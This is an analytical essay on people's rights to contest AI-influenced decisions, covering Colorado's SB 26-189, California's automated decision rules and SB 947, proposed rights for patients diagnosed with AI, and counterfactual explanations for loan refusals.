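Colorado's 2024 AI Act would have required developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, but it never took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed its replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), on 14 May 2026. The law firm Davis Polk notes that the new act omits the duty of care, impact assessments and mandatory risk-management programmes. Colorado thus dropped much of its plan to check systems and focused on informing individuals and letting them object, roughly the reverse of the EU's approach to medical devices.

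The act applies to decisions made on or after 1 January 2027 in education, employment, housing, finance, insurance, health care and essential government services. It covers a decision if software "materially influences" it, meaning that the software's output is more than a minimal factor and affects the outcome, for instance by scoring or ranking people.

An employee's approval doesn't exempt a decision from the act, so the letting company can't avoid its duties by having someone click through the list. ZwillGen, another law firm, suggests that a company might still argue that the system had no material influence if a reviewer examined every output alongside the inputs and used independent judgement. That argument would be hard to make about a score that determined who went on the refusal list.

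Before using the software, the company must give clear notice, which can be a prominent link on its website. If it refuses the woman, it has 30 days to describe the decision and the software's role in plain language, explain her rights, and tell her how to find out the software's name, version and developer and where its data came from.

Draft rules from the state attorney general's office would also require a company to give the principal reasons for a decision and disclose the person's score. Under the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), published in August, it would not be enough to tell someone that they fell short of the company's internal standards. In one example, a tenant must pay a larger deposit because of a risk score of 82 out of 100, based on rental history and credit score. A company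 that can't explain how the software influenced a decision would be breaking the law, which may discourage landlords from buying tools they don't understand.

### Correction and reconsideration in Colorado

Someone who is refused in Colorado can ask for two things, the first of which is the correction of inaccurate personal data. If the software had recorded another person's eviction against the woman, she could have the record corrected. But the act doesn't require anyone to correct "opinions, predictions, scores, or protected evaluations", so she can't use this right to dispute a score of 41 based on accurate data.

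She can dispute it by asking for human review and reconsideration. The act defines human review more fully than the GDPR does. The reviewer must be trained, have authority to override the decision, consider the available relevant evidence, and not default to the software's output. The reviewer must also have enough information to understand the software's limitations and the main factors behind its output. Developers must give the companies that use their software a description of its known limitations and instructions for human review.

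Under the August draft, if a refusal resulted from missing information, the company would have to tell the woman what was missing. It would not have to accept any new evidence from her until she asked for a review. She could then send proof of her savings and explain the three years with her mother.

The company has to offer a review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", a phrase the act doesn't define. A landlord with 200 applicants for one flat might argue that reviewing every refusal would cost too much. A review may also come too late, since the company has 30 days to send the notice and the act doesn't require it to keep the flat empty in the meantime. The act also doesn't require the reviewer to approve an applicant with a good case.

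### Exemptions for health care and insurance

The act covers health care as one of its seven areas, but its exemptions remove most patients' rights. The notice and review provisions do not apply to doctors, hospitals and health plans covered by HIPAA, except in decisions about employment. They also don't apply to medical devices that the FDA oversees. If the man with the mole lived in Denver, his doctor would have to give him a general notice that the practice uses advanced technologies, which could appear among other notices about patients' rights. The act would not entitle him to reasons or to a second look at the mole.

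There are two smaller exceptions. A hospital that uses software to decide whether a patient qualifies for discounted care must tell the patient what role the software plays and, where applicable, how to request a human review. The HIPAA exemption also covers only health care providers that operate from a location in Colorado, so an online clinic in another state may have to follow the act unless its software is an FDA-regulated device. A Colorado patient could therefore have stronger rights against an out-of-state online clinic than against a local hospital.

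Colorado already regulates insurers' use of algorithms under a separate law, and the act treats insurers subject to that law as compliant. Lenders can use the notices that federal credit law requires if those notices also contain what the act requires.

### What Colorado's rules leave undecided

The attorney general must adopt rules by 1 January 2027. The office published a first draft on 11 August 2026 and an interim draft on 6 October, and held a hearing on 26 October. Davis Polk treats the act's start date as depending on the rules being ready, but the clause that sets the date contains no such condition. If the rules are late, companies would presumably have to follow the statute without them.

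The rules could still change which decisions the act covers. According to Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions*, the August draft asked the public to help choose between two tests for when a tool is regulated, and the choice will decide whether some of the most common recruiting tools are covered. The October draft included a presumption of material influence. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objected on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that the presumption went beyond the statute. The presumption matters to the woman because she doesn't have the evidence of how the company's employees use the scores, and the company does.

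The standard for reviewers is also unsettled. Ogletree Deakins (2026) reports that the August draft would strengthen the reviewer's independence and authority to override the software. The statute requires the company only to designate someone with authority and training, so it might allow the employee who approved the list to review the refusal.

Another dispute is about how specific the reasons must be. Contestability's *Making review rights usable* summarises a comment that Kerry Thornhill, a graduate student, filed on the October draft. Telling a rejected job applicant that the employer considered "employment information" gives her nothing to check. If she learns that the employer recorded four months of relevant experience and required twelve, she can question the record or whether the requirement was applied properly. The August draft requires somewhat less detail, since "credit score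 and length of employment" counts as specific enough under it. Thornhill also asked for records, made at the time, of what the human reviewer considered, which would help show whether a review was real.

Companies want more time, and Crenshaw asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first duties, or failing that a grace period or staged deadlines. The attorney general has offered only to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" at first. The Chamber is right that companies can't easily train reviewers to a standard that may not be final until shortly before it applies. But a year's delay would also postpone more basic duties, such as telling applicants that software contributed to their rejection, which hardly depend on the details of the rules. Consumer groups including EPIC have asked for stronger rules.

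### California's privacy rules and the human appeal

California's privacy agency finalised its rules on automated decision-making technology in July 2025, and companies must comply from 1 January 2027. The rules cover significant decisions about housing, jobs, lending, education and health care. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) points out in *A view from DC* that many systems may escape the rules because the underlying privacy act applies only to certain businesses. These are mainly businesses with annual revenue above about $26 million or data on at least 100,000 people or households, and many landlords fall below both thresholds.

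California's rules apply if software replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A person counts as involved only if she knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with other relevant information, and has authority to change the decision. The letting company's employee did not analyse anything, so the rules would cover the refusal. If a more careful employee had met all three conditions, the rules would not cover it, and the woman would have no right to an appeal under them. The UK's rules are similar in this respect.

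Where the rules apply, the company must notify people before it uses the software on them, and they can ask for information about its logic and how the company used the output. They can also opt out and have the decision made without the software, unless the company offers a human appeal instead. The reviewer in an appeal must be able to interpret the software's output, must consider what the person submits, and must have authority to overturn the decision.

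The company makes that choice, and it will probably prefer appeals, because only people the software has refused will appeal. With an opt-out, the company must assess by hand everyone who asks, including people the software would have accepted. If the woman had opted out, someone would have read about her three missing years before the flat went to another tenant, but she would have had to foresee that the software would misjudge her. With an appeal, she can wait for the result and object only if it is bad, so a quick appeal could be better for her than an opt-out.

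She might get neither an opt-out nor an appeal if she were applying for a job. A second exception lets an employer refuse an opt-out if it uses the software solely to assess how well applicants would do the work, and the software works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. The employer doesn't have to offer an appeal instead. A wrongly rejected applicant would have to argue that the tool doesn't work, which is much harder than showing that it made a mistake about her.

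California's rules are of little use for contesting a diagnosis, because the state's privacy act largely exempts medical information that HIPAA or California's medical privacy law already protects. A separate law, SB 1120, regulates health insurers' use of algorithms.

### Automated dismissal under California's SB 947

California's No Robo Bosses Act, SB 947, became law in September 2026 and applies from 1 July 2027. It concerns discipline and dismissal, so it wouldn't help the woman if an employer refused to hire her. It would help if she got the job and software later recommended firing her.

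CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026) explains that the law bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone, and imposes new duties if they rely on one primarily. In that case, according to SmarterArticles' *No Robo Bosses Act* (2026), a human reviewer must corroborate the output with other information, such as personnel records, work samples or witness interviews. The employer may not use output that the reviewer can't corroborate or finds inaccurate, incomplete or misleading.

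In 2018 a lawyer for Amazon wrote that its productivity system "automatically generates any warnings or terminations" without input from supervisors. Amazon denied that it dismissed people automatically and said that supervisors could override the process. Under SB 947 the power to override would not be enough, because someone would have to look for supporting evidence in every case. SmarterArticles raises the concern that the reviewer may check the system against its own numbers. If the software flags a worker for idle time and the reviewer only confirms the idle time in the same log, she won't find out whether the scanner was broken.

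The employee learns about the software only afterwards, from a written notice. She can then ask for a description of the data about her that the system mainly used. The official digest in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) mentions no right to have the employer reconsider.

Earlier versions of the bill would have given workers a copy of the last 12 months of that data, covered "deactivation" as well as dismissal, and let workers sue for damages. The final law refers to employees instead of workers, so it is unlikely to help an independent contractor whose account a platform has blocked. In 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a previous bill that would have required employers to tell workers in advance which systems they used in decisions about them. He thought its notice requirements were unfocused and would affect businesses using even innocuous tools. The final law meets his objection by limiting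 notices to people the employer has disciplined or dismissed, but this means nobody can correct a faulty record before the software uses it.

### Checks before a decision and appeals after it

SB 947 requires a check before the decision, while Colorado's law provides an appeal afterwards. A check protects even people who would never complain, and if refused tenants appeal as rarely as Medicare Advantage patients, it is the only protection most of them will have. But the person doing the check usually hasn't heard from them. The woman could have easily explained why she had no rental history, but even a careful employee might not have found the reason in her file.

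Human involvement before a decision and human review after it therefore work best together, but the UK's articles and California's privacy rules make one replace the other. If an employee is meaningfully involved before the decision, the applicant loses the right to a review afterwards, even though careful employees still make mistakes. Colorado's approach is better for applicants, because a proper check makes an appeal less likely to be needed but still allows one. It also costs more, since a company that already pays people to read applications must pay again to have them reconsidered.

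| | UK, Articles 22A to 22D | Colorado, SB 26-189 | California, privacy rules | California, SB 947 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which decisions are covered? | Significant decisions without meaningful human involvement | Decisions in listed areas that software materially influences | Significant decisions without qualifying human involvement | Discipline or dismissal based solely or primarily on software |
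| Is the person told? | Yes | Yes, before the decision and within 30 days after a bad outcome | Yes, beforehand | Yes, afterwards |
| Can she get reasons? | Information about the decision | The software's role; the draft rules add the principal reasons | The logic and how the business used the output, on request | A description of the data used, on request |
| Can she get a human review? | Yes | Yes, if commercially reasonable | Yes, if the business offers an appeal instead of an opt-out | Only the employer's own check beforehand |
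| Must a wrong outcome change? | No express duty | No express duty | No express duty | The employer may not use an output it cannot corroborate |
| Who enforces the rules? | ICO and courts | Attorney general | Privacy agency and attorney general | Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors |
| Can she sue under them? | Yes | No | No | No |

In the American cases, if a company denies someone a review, that person depends on a public official to act. In Colorado, only the attorney general can enforce the notice and review rights. Until 2030, the office must first give a company 60 days to correct any fixable violation, unless the company broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. A company could therefore ignore the woman's request and provide the review only after a warning, when she would probably already be living somewhere else.

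The state also expects to spend little on this work. For the financial year 2026–27, legislators gave the attorney general's department $46,190 to implement the act, assuming it would need an additional 0.4 of a full-time employee. The act will be in force for only half of that year, and the office has other consumer protection staff. Even so, such a small budget suggests that the office will pursue companies that draw many complaints rather than individual refusals.

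California's SB 947 sets a civil penalty of $500 per violation, which may not worry an employer that wants to dismiss one person but could matter to one that dismisses hundreds. Individuals in both states keep their rights under other laws, so the woman could sue if she had evidence that the refusal was discriminatory. She has none, and neither state lets her sue simply because nobody properly reviewed her application.

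## Proposed rights for patients diagnosed with AI

Colorado exempts most doctors and hospitals from its duty to offer a review, and the EU's AI Act gives the man with the mole no right to an explanation. Some scholars have tried to work out what rights a patient like him should have. *The four dimensions of contestable AI diagnostics*, by the bioethicists Ploug and Holm (2020), begins with what a patient would need to know to challenge a diagnosis.

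### Explanation as a means of contesting

Almost everyone who writes guidelines on AI wants it to be explainable, but they mean different things by that. A hospital could tell a patient only that a machine had reached her diagnosis from her health data, or it could try to show that the diagnosis was scientifically the best explanation of all her symptoms. Ploug and Holm propose a standard in between, in which an explanation is sufficient if the patient can use it to contest the diagnosis effectively. They take this standard from the GDPR's right to contest, much as Bayamlioglu does, but they apply it whenever a doctor uses advice from AI, not only when software decides alone.

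A patient may want to contest the data the AI system used, because her records are out of date or because she considers some of them private. She may suspect that the system is biased against people like her, or doubt that it performs well enough. She may also object to how the hospital divides work between software and staff, since doctors can come to rely too much on software and eventually lose skills.

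On performance, Ploug and Holm point out that a patient gains little by complaining that the system is sometimes wrong. She also needs to know the main findings behind her diagnosis, what else it might be, and what would make the doctor reconsider.

The final list has thirteen pieces of information. The table fills them in with invented details for the man with the mole. "Device file" means the manufacturer's technical documentation and monitoring reports, which describe the tool in general. "His case" means somebody has to record or look up the answer for him.

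| What he can ask | What the practice might answer | Where the answer comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 1. What types of data about me did you use? | A photograph of the mole, your age and the mole's position | His case |
| 2. Where did the data come from? | Your doctor took the photograph; your age was in your record | His case |
| 3. What did the developers train the tool on? | 40,000 photographs of moles, 3% of them on dark skin | Device file |
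| 4. Who labelled the training data? | Dermatologists, with a biopsy result for every melanoma | Device file |
| 5. Did anyone test for bias? | Yes, by age and sex, but not by skin colour | Device file |
| 6. How well does the tool perform? | It misses 8 in every 100 melanomas and wrongly flags 15 in every 100 harmless moles | Device file |
| 7. How did the manufacturer measure that? | On 6,000 stored photographs from two hospitals | Device file |
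| 8. What were the main indicators? | An even colour and a regular border | His case |
| 9. What were the alternatives? | Melanoma, 6%; another skin cancer, 2% | His case |
| 10. When would you reconsider? | If the mole grows, changes colour or bleeds | Both |
| 11. What did the AI do? | It classified the photograph as benign | His case |
| 12. What did people do? | Your doctor took the photograph and accepted the result | His case |
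| 13. Who is responsible? | Your doctor, for the diagnosis | His case |

Five of the answers could come from the device file. They are the same for every patient, and a manufacturer that tests and monitors its tool properly should already have them. Most of the other answers depend on what the practice recorded at the time, so a right to this information would be of little use without a duty to keep it.

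The ninth answer is probably the most useful to him. "Benign" sounds final, but many people told they had a 6% chance of melanoma would see a dermatologist, whatever they thought of the training data. The eighth answer is the hardest to give honestly, because a complex model weighs many features at once, and "an even colour and a regular border" may be only a rough reconstruction of what it did.

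Under Ploug and Holm's proposal, the doctor must tell every patient that she used advice from an AI, but she can leave the rest of the thirteen answers until a patient asks. Developers and hospitals must have the answers ready, and hospitals must train staff to help patients judge whether they have grounds to object.

Holm and Ploug (2024), in *Co-Reasoning and Epistemic Inequality in AI Supported Medical Decision-Making*, compare the doctor to a car mechanic. Most customers never discuss the repair, which is fine as long as the mechanic will explain it to anyone who asks. They also reject the view that an explanation succeeds if it wins the patient's trust. By that standard, the doctor could tell the man about the biopsies and not mention the missing test for skin colour.

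All thirteen items are pieces of information, and the 2020 paper leaves open who has to reconsider the diagnosis once the patient objects. In the lecture slides *AI in medicine*, Holm (2024) acknowledges that patients sometimes need an adequate response to their challenge more than an explanation. A second opinion would be one such response.

### A right to a second opinion

*The right to a second opinion on Artificial Intelligence diagnosis* (Ploug and Holm, 2023) argues that patients should be able to get an independent assessment of any AI-supported diagnosis. The health service would have to arrange this assessment, not merely allow it.

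The argument for these rights starts from the claim that people have a right to protect themselves effectively against harm. AI will harm some patients however strictly governments regulate it, because no developer has perfect data and it would be wrong to hold back a tool that is as good as the average doctor just because it makes mistakes. Risk-based regulation, such as the EU's AI Act, can reduce errors across the population, but it does nothing for a patient with a wrong result.

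Consent and refusal do not protect patients fully. A patient who refuses AI avoids its mistakes but does not correct them, and she also loses its benefits. As the tools improve, she loses more by refusing, so she is less likely to refuse. If she asks for a second opinion instead, she keeps the first result and gets it checked.

Ploug and Holm argue that the right should be specific to AI, even though doctors make mistakes too, because doctors tend to defer to software, which weakens the check that patients assume they are getting. They also note that a model that doesn't change produces the same output for the same input every time, so there is no point in running it again, whereas a doctor can reconsider.

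This second contrast is weaker than it looks. The man could come back in a month with a new photograph and get a different result from the same tool. A doctor who reconsiders her own diagnosis may look mainly for evidence that she was right, as Ploug and Holm concede. They had also argued in 2020 that nothing justifies a double standard for AI and doctors. In *Right to Contest AI Diagnostics* (2021), they required that any right to contest AI be an application of a more general right to contest medical decisions. A right to a second opinion on any serious diagnosis would fit these earlier views better.

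More surprisingly, they think patients should have a right to be offered an AI diagnosis that no doctor can explain, if it is likely to be better than a human one. They find this acceptable partly because a second opinion gives the patient some protection that doesn't depend on understanding the system.

The second opinion could come from another AI system instead of a doctor. Doctors are expensive, and if they lose skills by relying on AI, their opinions will be less valuable. Ploug and Holm expect competing AI systems to become available at a reasonable price. An AI might also help in urgent cases, where there is seldom time to find another doctor. But a doctor can give reasons, and patients may trust a doctor more. Ploug and Holm suggest letting patients choose between the two for now, though they think evidence might eventually justify offering only the AI.

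Some clinicians already use AI for second opinions. In interviews for *Exploring the Views of Dermatologists, General Practitioners, and Melanographers*, experienced clinicians described consulting AI when they were still unsure about a mole. They disagreed about whether this was more like asking an expert or a less experienced colleague. But the clinician decides when to ask in these cases, so a doctor who feels sure of a wrong answer won't consult the AI.

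### When a second AI is independent

Ploug and Holm say that the second system must be substantially independent of the first, but they leave what that requires to future research.

If two tools each miss 80 of 1,000 melanomas and their mistakes are unrelated, the second tool will miss about 6 of the 80 that the first one missed and catch the other 74. But if both developers trained their tools on the same photographs, with very few pictures of dark skin, the tools may fail on the same patients. If the second tool misses 60 of the 80 melanomas that the first one missed, it catches only 20 of them, although its overall accuracy is the same.

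A second opinion of this kind can be worse than none. A man whose mole has been classified as benign by two AI tools will feel surer than he did after the first result, and may be slower to have it checked again if it changes.

Tools from different companies can still make the same mistakes, because the companies may have licensed the same images, hired the same dermatologists to label them, or built on the same pretrained model. Even with separate training data, two tools can both go wrong if the doctor sends them the same blurred photograph. A better test than checking who made the tools would be to run both on the same confirmed cases and count how many of the first tool's mistakes the second repeats. Hospitals that monitor performance could supply those cases.

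A dermatologist who examines the mole itself doesn't depend on the photograph, but she too should form her own view before learning what the software concluded.

### Refusing AI altogether

Ploug and Holm also defend a right to refuse AI, but for a different reason. They argue that patients who worry about what AI will do to medicine or society should be able to act on that worry as citizens, provided it is rational and they can defend it in terms other citizens could accept.

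Iñigo de Miguel Beriain agrees that patients should have this right but objects to the reason given for it. He argues that a hospital that accepted only rational worries would have to judge each patient's ideology or religion. He bases the right on individual autonomy and social pluralism instead, and would limit it where respecting a refusal would cost too much, deprive other patients of adequate care, or make a doctor cause unnecessary harm or give futile treatment.

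This seems the more workable basis, since nobody at a screening clinic is in a position to assess a patient's political reasoning. But the limit on cost could take away much of the right. In the Swedish mammography trial, AI allowed a single radiologist to read the low-risk images. A screening service reorganised around such a system might say it couldn't afford a second radiologist for every woman who objected.

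The law is also unclear. Redrup Hill and colleagues explain that British patients can refuse treatment for any reason, including distrust of AI. It is less certain that they can stop a laboratory from using AI to analyse a sample they have already given.

In *Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI*, Yu (2026) adds that a right to refuse is meaningful only if patients have a reasonable alternative without AI. Yu also points to patients who can't easily use the right, such as those who are unconscious or delirious, and to teenagers who are happy with AI when their parents are not.

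### The case for accuracy over explanation

The philosopher Alex London thinks the demand for explanations can harm patients. *The Allure of Simplicity* classifies this view as reliabilism, whose supporters want doctors to judge AI by the same standards of evidence as other medical interventions.

London points out that medicine often works without explanations. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they are still unsure why lithium stabilises mood. Doctors have also relied on explanations that were wrong. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because, in theory, removing more tissue would stop the cancer from returning, until clinical trials disproved the theory. If hospitals choose a less accurate model because people can follow its reasoning, some patients will get a wrong diagnosis that a more accurate model would have avoided.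 London wants hospitals to test each system against current practice and use it only for tasks where it has passed the test.

Both sides in this debate cite a model that predicted which patients would die of pneumonia. It rated people with asthma as less likely to die than others, because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. Critics of opaque AI see this as a reason to use models that doctors can inspect. London replies that the prediction was correct for patients who got the usual care, and that the mistake would be to use it for a different purpose, such as deciding who doesn't need intensive care.

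Ploug and Holm respond that contesting a diagnosis requires much less than following the model's calculations. Of the thirteen answers, only the one about the main indicators depends much on looking inside the model. A hospital could therefore use the most accurate black box available and still give patients nearly all the other answers. Two of those cover what London cares about, which is how well the tool performs and how its performance was measured. London is really arguing against people who would keep unexplainable systems out of medicine, and Ploug and Holm aren't among them.

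They mainly disagree about whether good evidence about a system is enough for a patient it misdiagnoses. The comparison with aspirin doesn't help much here, because someone with a headache soon finds out whether the aspirin worked, while the man with the mole didn't learn for a year that his result was wrong.

A more practical worry is that second opinions will overturn correct results. Suppose a tool tells 1,000 patients that their moles are benign, and five of them have melanoma. If all 1,000 get a second opinion from a tool that catches four of the five but wrongly flags 15% of harmless moles, about 150 people will have a needless biopsy. Far fewer will if patients ask only when they have a reason. If 50 people ask because their moles itch or have changed, and three of them have melanoma, the second tool will wrongly flag about seven, but it won't help the two people with melanoma who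 don't ask.

The opposite mistake is more dangerous, because a patient correctly diagnosed with cancer might get a mistaken all-clear from a second opinion and put off surgery. Ploug and Holm give no rule for when the two opinions conflict. A sensible rule would be to do a further test, such as a biopsy, rather than let the later opinion automatically replace the earlier one.

Ploug and Holm accept that their proposals would cost money, because staff would have to collect information and learn to explain it, and second opinions would add to doctors' work. They suggest that whoever pays should consider how much the decision matters to the patient and how likely the system is to be wrong. In 2021 they also required the right to contest to be proportional to the potential costs to others, a condition close to de Miguel Beriain's limits on refusal. Yu would allow exceptions in emergencies, when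 the delay from a long discussion beforehand could harm the patient.

### What patients say they want

Surveys give conflicting answers about whether patients care more about accuracy or explanation, partly because researchers ask in different ways.

*Population Preferences for Performance and Explainability of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (Ploug, Sundby and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 1,027 Danish adults. Each person made 12 choices between three imaginary AI systems, with the option of picking none. The systems differed in six features. Whether a doctor had final responsibility accounted for 46.8% of the features' combined influence on the choices, the quality of the explanation for 27.3%, testing for discrimination for 14.8%, and performance for only 6.6%.

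This doesn't mean that Danes are indifferent to accuracy. Every system in the survey was at least as good as a doctor, so nobody had to accept a tool worse than a doctor to get an explanation. The researchers acknowledge that including worse systems would probably have changed the result.

For *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026) surveyed 3,000 adults in the United States, asking them to imagine having a rash that an AI would diagnose from a photograph. Each person compared six pairs of visits. People were 18.4 percentage points more likely to choose a visit if a clinician was present, 32.5 points more likely if the AI was better than a specialist rather than worse than a general practitioner, and 11.1 points more likely if the FDA had approved the AI.

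The two surveys agree more than these figures suggest. An AI as good as a general practitioner gained 19.1 of the 32.5 points. Making it better than a specialist added the other 13.4, less than the clinician's presence did. People in both countries seem to want a competent system first, and after that they care at least as much about having a doctor involved as about further improvements to the AI.

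*Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* describes a similar contrast between two other studies. In a dermatology survey, patients gave explainability slightly more weight than accuracy (26.6% against 20.6%). But when members of British citizens' juries had to choose between a more accurate system and a more explainable one, 86% to 92% chose accuracy for health care. They tended to favor explainability for uses such as criminal justice.

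None of these results shows how much people value a right to contest, because the Danish and American surveys varied features such as explanations and official approval but offered no way to challenge a result. The best evidence comes from a smaller study, *Patient apprehensions about the use of artificial intelligence in healthcare* (Richardson, Smith and colleagues, 2021), which drew on 15 focus groups with 87 patients, held between November 2019 and February 2020. Participants wanted to be able to opt out of AI, and to dispute its recommendations or correct them if they were wrong. Some expected their doctors to provide a second opinion on its recommendations.

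The participants in these groups were 93% white, nearly half had worked in health care, and none reported any experience of AI in their own care. People who have since received a wrong result from AI may want something more specific. In a later study, *Patient information needs for transparent and trustworthy cardiovascular artificial intelligence*, 28 of 42 participants thought it important to help decide whether to use AI in their care, and 31 wanted a health professional to explain decisions based on it. Others were happy to let their doctors choose, as long as somebody told them.

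Patients can want safeguards and still like the technology. *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients* found that 62% of about 12,650 patients were positive about hospitals that use AI to help with diagnosis.

### Proposals from 2025 and 2026

Ploug, Holm and three co-authors brought several of these ideas together in a 2025 commentary in the *Journal of the Royal Society of Medicine*. According to the Royal Society of Medicine's *The need for patient rights in AI-driven healthcare*, they argue that the EU's risk-based rules overlook differences in what patients value, ignore long-term effects on health care, and leave patients without influence. They want patients to have rights to:

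- request an explanation;
- give or withdraw consent;
- seek a second opinion;
- refuse diagnosis or screening based on publicly available data without their consent.

The last of these is new. It would matter if, for example, a health service used software to look for signs of depression in people's public social media posts. Someone the software flagged might never have asked for a diagnosis, and so would have had no chance to refuse it beforehand.

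Van Kolfschooten's *Towards an EU Charter of Digital Patients' Rights* (2025) proposes a single set of patients' rights in EU law, because national laws no longer protect patients well enough from the risks of AI. According to *Guiding Policymakers Toward Better AI Ethics Integration in Healthcare Regulation*, the proposed rights include a right not to be subject to automated medical decisions and a right to meaningful human contact. The proposal puts more weight on human involvement than Ploug and Holm do. They would accept a second opinion from another machine and want patients to be able to choose a fully automated diagnosis.

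In October 2026 Yu proposed that patients have the right to know what AI does in their care, to choose and contest its use, and to have meaningful human involvement. A patient who contests a recommendation could get a human review or a further clinical assessment. Clinicians would need enough information and authority to suspend or reverse a decision. Protection would increase with the potential harm and with how much the AI decides by itself, so the man with the mole could expect more than someone whose doctor uses AI to type up notes.

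Yu's version comes closest to a complete right to contest, because the patient's objection goes to someone who can change the result. The commentary's right to a second opinion gives a patient a new assessment, but the treating doctor might still disregard it. Yu also recognises that a hospital can formally respect all these rights without protecting anybody, and wants researchers to test whether the rights work in practice. Yu doesn't specify an outside body to settle the matter if doctor and patient still disagree.

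### People who ask a chatbot

These proposals mostly assume that patients receive AI diagnoses through a doctor or hospital. Suppose a woman uploads a photograph of her mole to a general chatbot, which tells her the mole looks harmless. She already knows she is using AI, so a right to be told this doesn't help her. But no doctor has seen the mole, and nobody has a duty to look at it again.

Device law may not help her either. *From Bench to Bedside* explains that the EU's Medical Device Regulation applies only to tools that companies explicitly market for a medical purpose, so a company can avoid it by labelling its product as general "wellness". *How does Generative AI Affect Patients' Rights?* reports that clinicians, too, already use general-purpose models that don't have to meet the requirements for high-risk systems.

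*From E-Patients to AI Patients* warns that the tools patients use on their own are powerful and barely regulated. It calls for stronger rules, research on how these tools affect people's lives, education, and for developers to design the tools with patients. It also recommends a list of seven AI rights by the Light Collective, a patient group. Education and better design could prevent some mistakes, but they don't give the woman anyone to turn to about an answer she has already received.

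She is better off than the man with the mole in one respect, because she has a copy of her whole conversation with the system and can show it to a doctor. But the doctor's opinion would be her first medical opinion, and a right to a second one is of little use to someone who asked a chatbot because she couldn't afford an appointment. A right to meaningful human contact would help her more, but only if a health service or the chatbot's provider had a duty to supply it.

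A patient who asks a chatbot about a mole can easily ask a second one. But developers train chatbots on much of the same text and images from the internet, so if the second also says the mole is harmless, its answer may add little evidence.

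## Proposals to give people evidence against a decision

With Ploug and Holm's thirteen answers, the man with the mole would know a good deal about how the tool reached its result. To get the result changed, he would also need reasons to think it was wrong. Several recent proposals are meant to provide such reasons, mostly for decisions about loans and job applications.

### The same explanation for a right and a wrong refusal

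Suppose a bank estimates the probability that an applicant will repay a loan from three inputs: her monthly income I and monthly debt payments D, both in thousands of euros, and her years in her current job, Y. Its model is

p̂ = 0.40 + 0.10 I − 0.20 D + 0.02 Y

where the hat marks an estimate. The bank approves the loan if p̂ is above a threshold τ of 0.70. One applicant earns €3,000 a month, pays €500 a month on debts and has been in her job for two years. Her estimate is 0.40 + 0.30 − 0.10 + 0.04 = 0.64, so the bank refuses her.

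The bank could give her a counterfactual explanation, naming a small change to her inputs that would have reversed the decision. She is 0.06 short of the threshold, so a single input would have to change by more than 0.06 divided by the size of its weight. For income, that is 0.06 / 0.10 = 0.6, so the bank can tell her that it would have approved the loan if she had earned more than €3,600 a month. It could just as truthfully say that it would have approved the loan if her debt payments had been below €200 a month (0.06 / 0.20 = 0.3), or if she had been in her job for more than five years (0.06 / 0.02 = 3).

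The calculation uses the model, the threshold and her inputs, but not whether she would repay. If 62% of people with her inputs repay their loans, the refusal is right by the bank's own standard. If 75% do, the model underestimates how likely people like her are to repay, and the refusal is a mistake. She gets the same explanation in both cases because p̂ is still 0.64.

Even with a perfect estimate, the bank would turn away people who would have repaid. If exactly 64 of every 100 people with her inputs would repay, it would refuse all 100 and give them all the same explanation.

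### Formal definitions of contest and recourse

Freiesleben and colleagues turn these distinctions into definitions. Let y be 1 if the person would repay and 0 if not. Let x be her true inputs, x̃ the inputs as the bank recorded them, and p(x) the true probability that someone with inputs x repays. Three decisions can then differ, where 1 means approval:

- The normatively correct decision, d* = y, approves exactly the people who would repay.
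- The epistemically correct decision, d(x), is 1 if p(x) > τ.
- The actual decision, d̂(x̃), is 1 if p̂(x̃) > τ.

A decision is normatively contestable if d̂(x̃) ≠ d*, and epistemically contestable if d̂(x̃) ≠ d(x). Both definitions use the bank's own aims and tolerance for risk as the standard.

Formally, recourse changes both y and the decision from 0 to 1, whereas someone who contests a refusal claims that y is already 1 and wants only the decision to change.

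There are also two weaker levels. A decision is "somewhere contestable" if the model would decide wrongly about some set of inputs close to the person's own, and the model is "somewhere inaccurate" if one of its estimates for such inputs is wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that the usual explanation techniques establish only these weaker levels, even when the person's intuitions about lending are correct.

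If two very similar applicants deserve the same decision but the model treats them differently, it is wrong about one of them, and a counterfactual explanation doesn't show which. In the paper's counterexample, the model has one input, x, between 0 and 1. The true probability equals x and the approval threshold is 0.5, but the faulty model estimates 2x when x is below 0.5. It estimates 0.40 for an applicant at 0.20 and refuses her, but it would estimate 0.52 for an applicant at 0.26 and approve them. Both true probabilities are below the threshold, so the approval is the mistake, and finding it doesn't help the refused applicant.

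They obtain similar results for two other techniques. LIME uses a simple weighted sum to approximate the model for cases similar to the person's, and Anchors looks for a set of conditions that is enough to determine the output.

The example of an applicant who would do better by asking for a larger loan comes from a German dataset of 1,000 borrowers. Raising the requested amount from 1,344 to 1,382 turned a refusal into an approval. The model, a decision tree with no limits on its growth, was right 68% of the time. Approving everyone would have been right about 70% of the time, so real lenders' models should produce fewer such odd results.

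### Evidence that could overturn a refusal

Freiesleben and colleagues propose other kinds of evidence. The simplest is proof that the bank used wrong information. Suppose the bank has recorded that the applicant pays €500 a month on debts, but she has paid off a car loan and now pays €150. With the correct figure, the model's estimate for her is 0.71, and the bank can hardly refuse her without doubting its own model. To find such errors, she would need to see the data about her and have what-if access, which would let her enter a limited number of alternative inputs and see the model's output.

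She may also know relevant facts that the model doesn't use, which they call overruling evidence. A student whose work is flagged by cheating-detection software could produce drafts and handwritten notes. The loan applicant could produce a signed contract for a better-paid job. Such evidence is overruling if it moves the true probability across the threshold.

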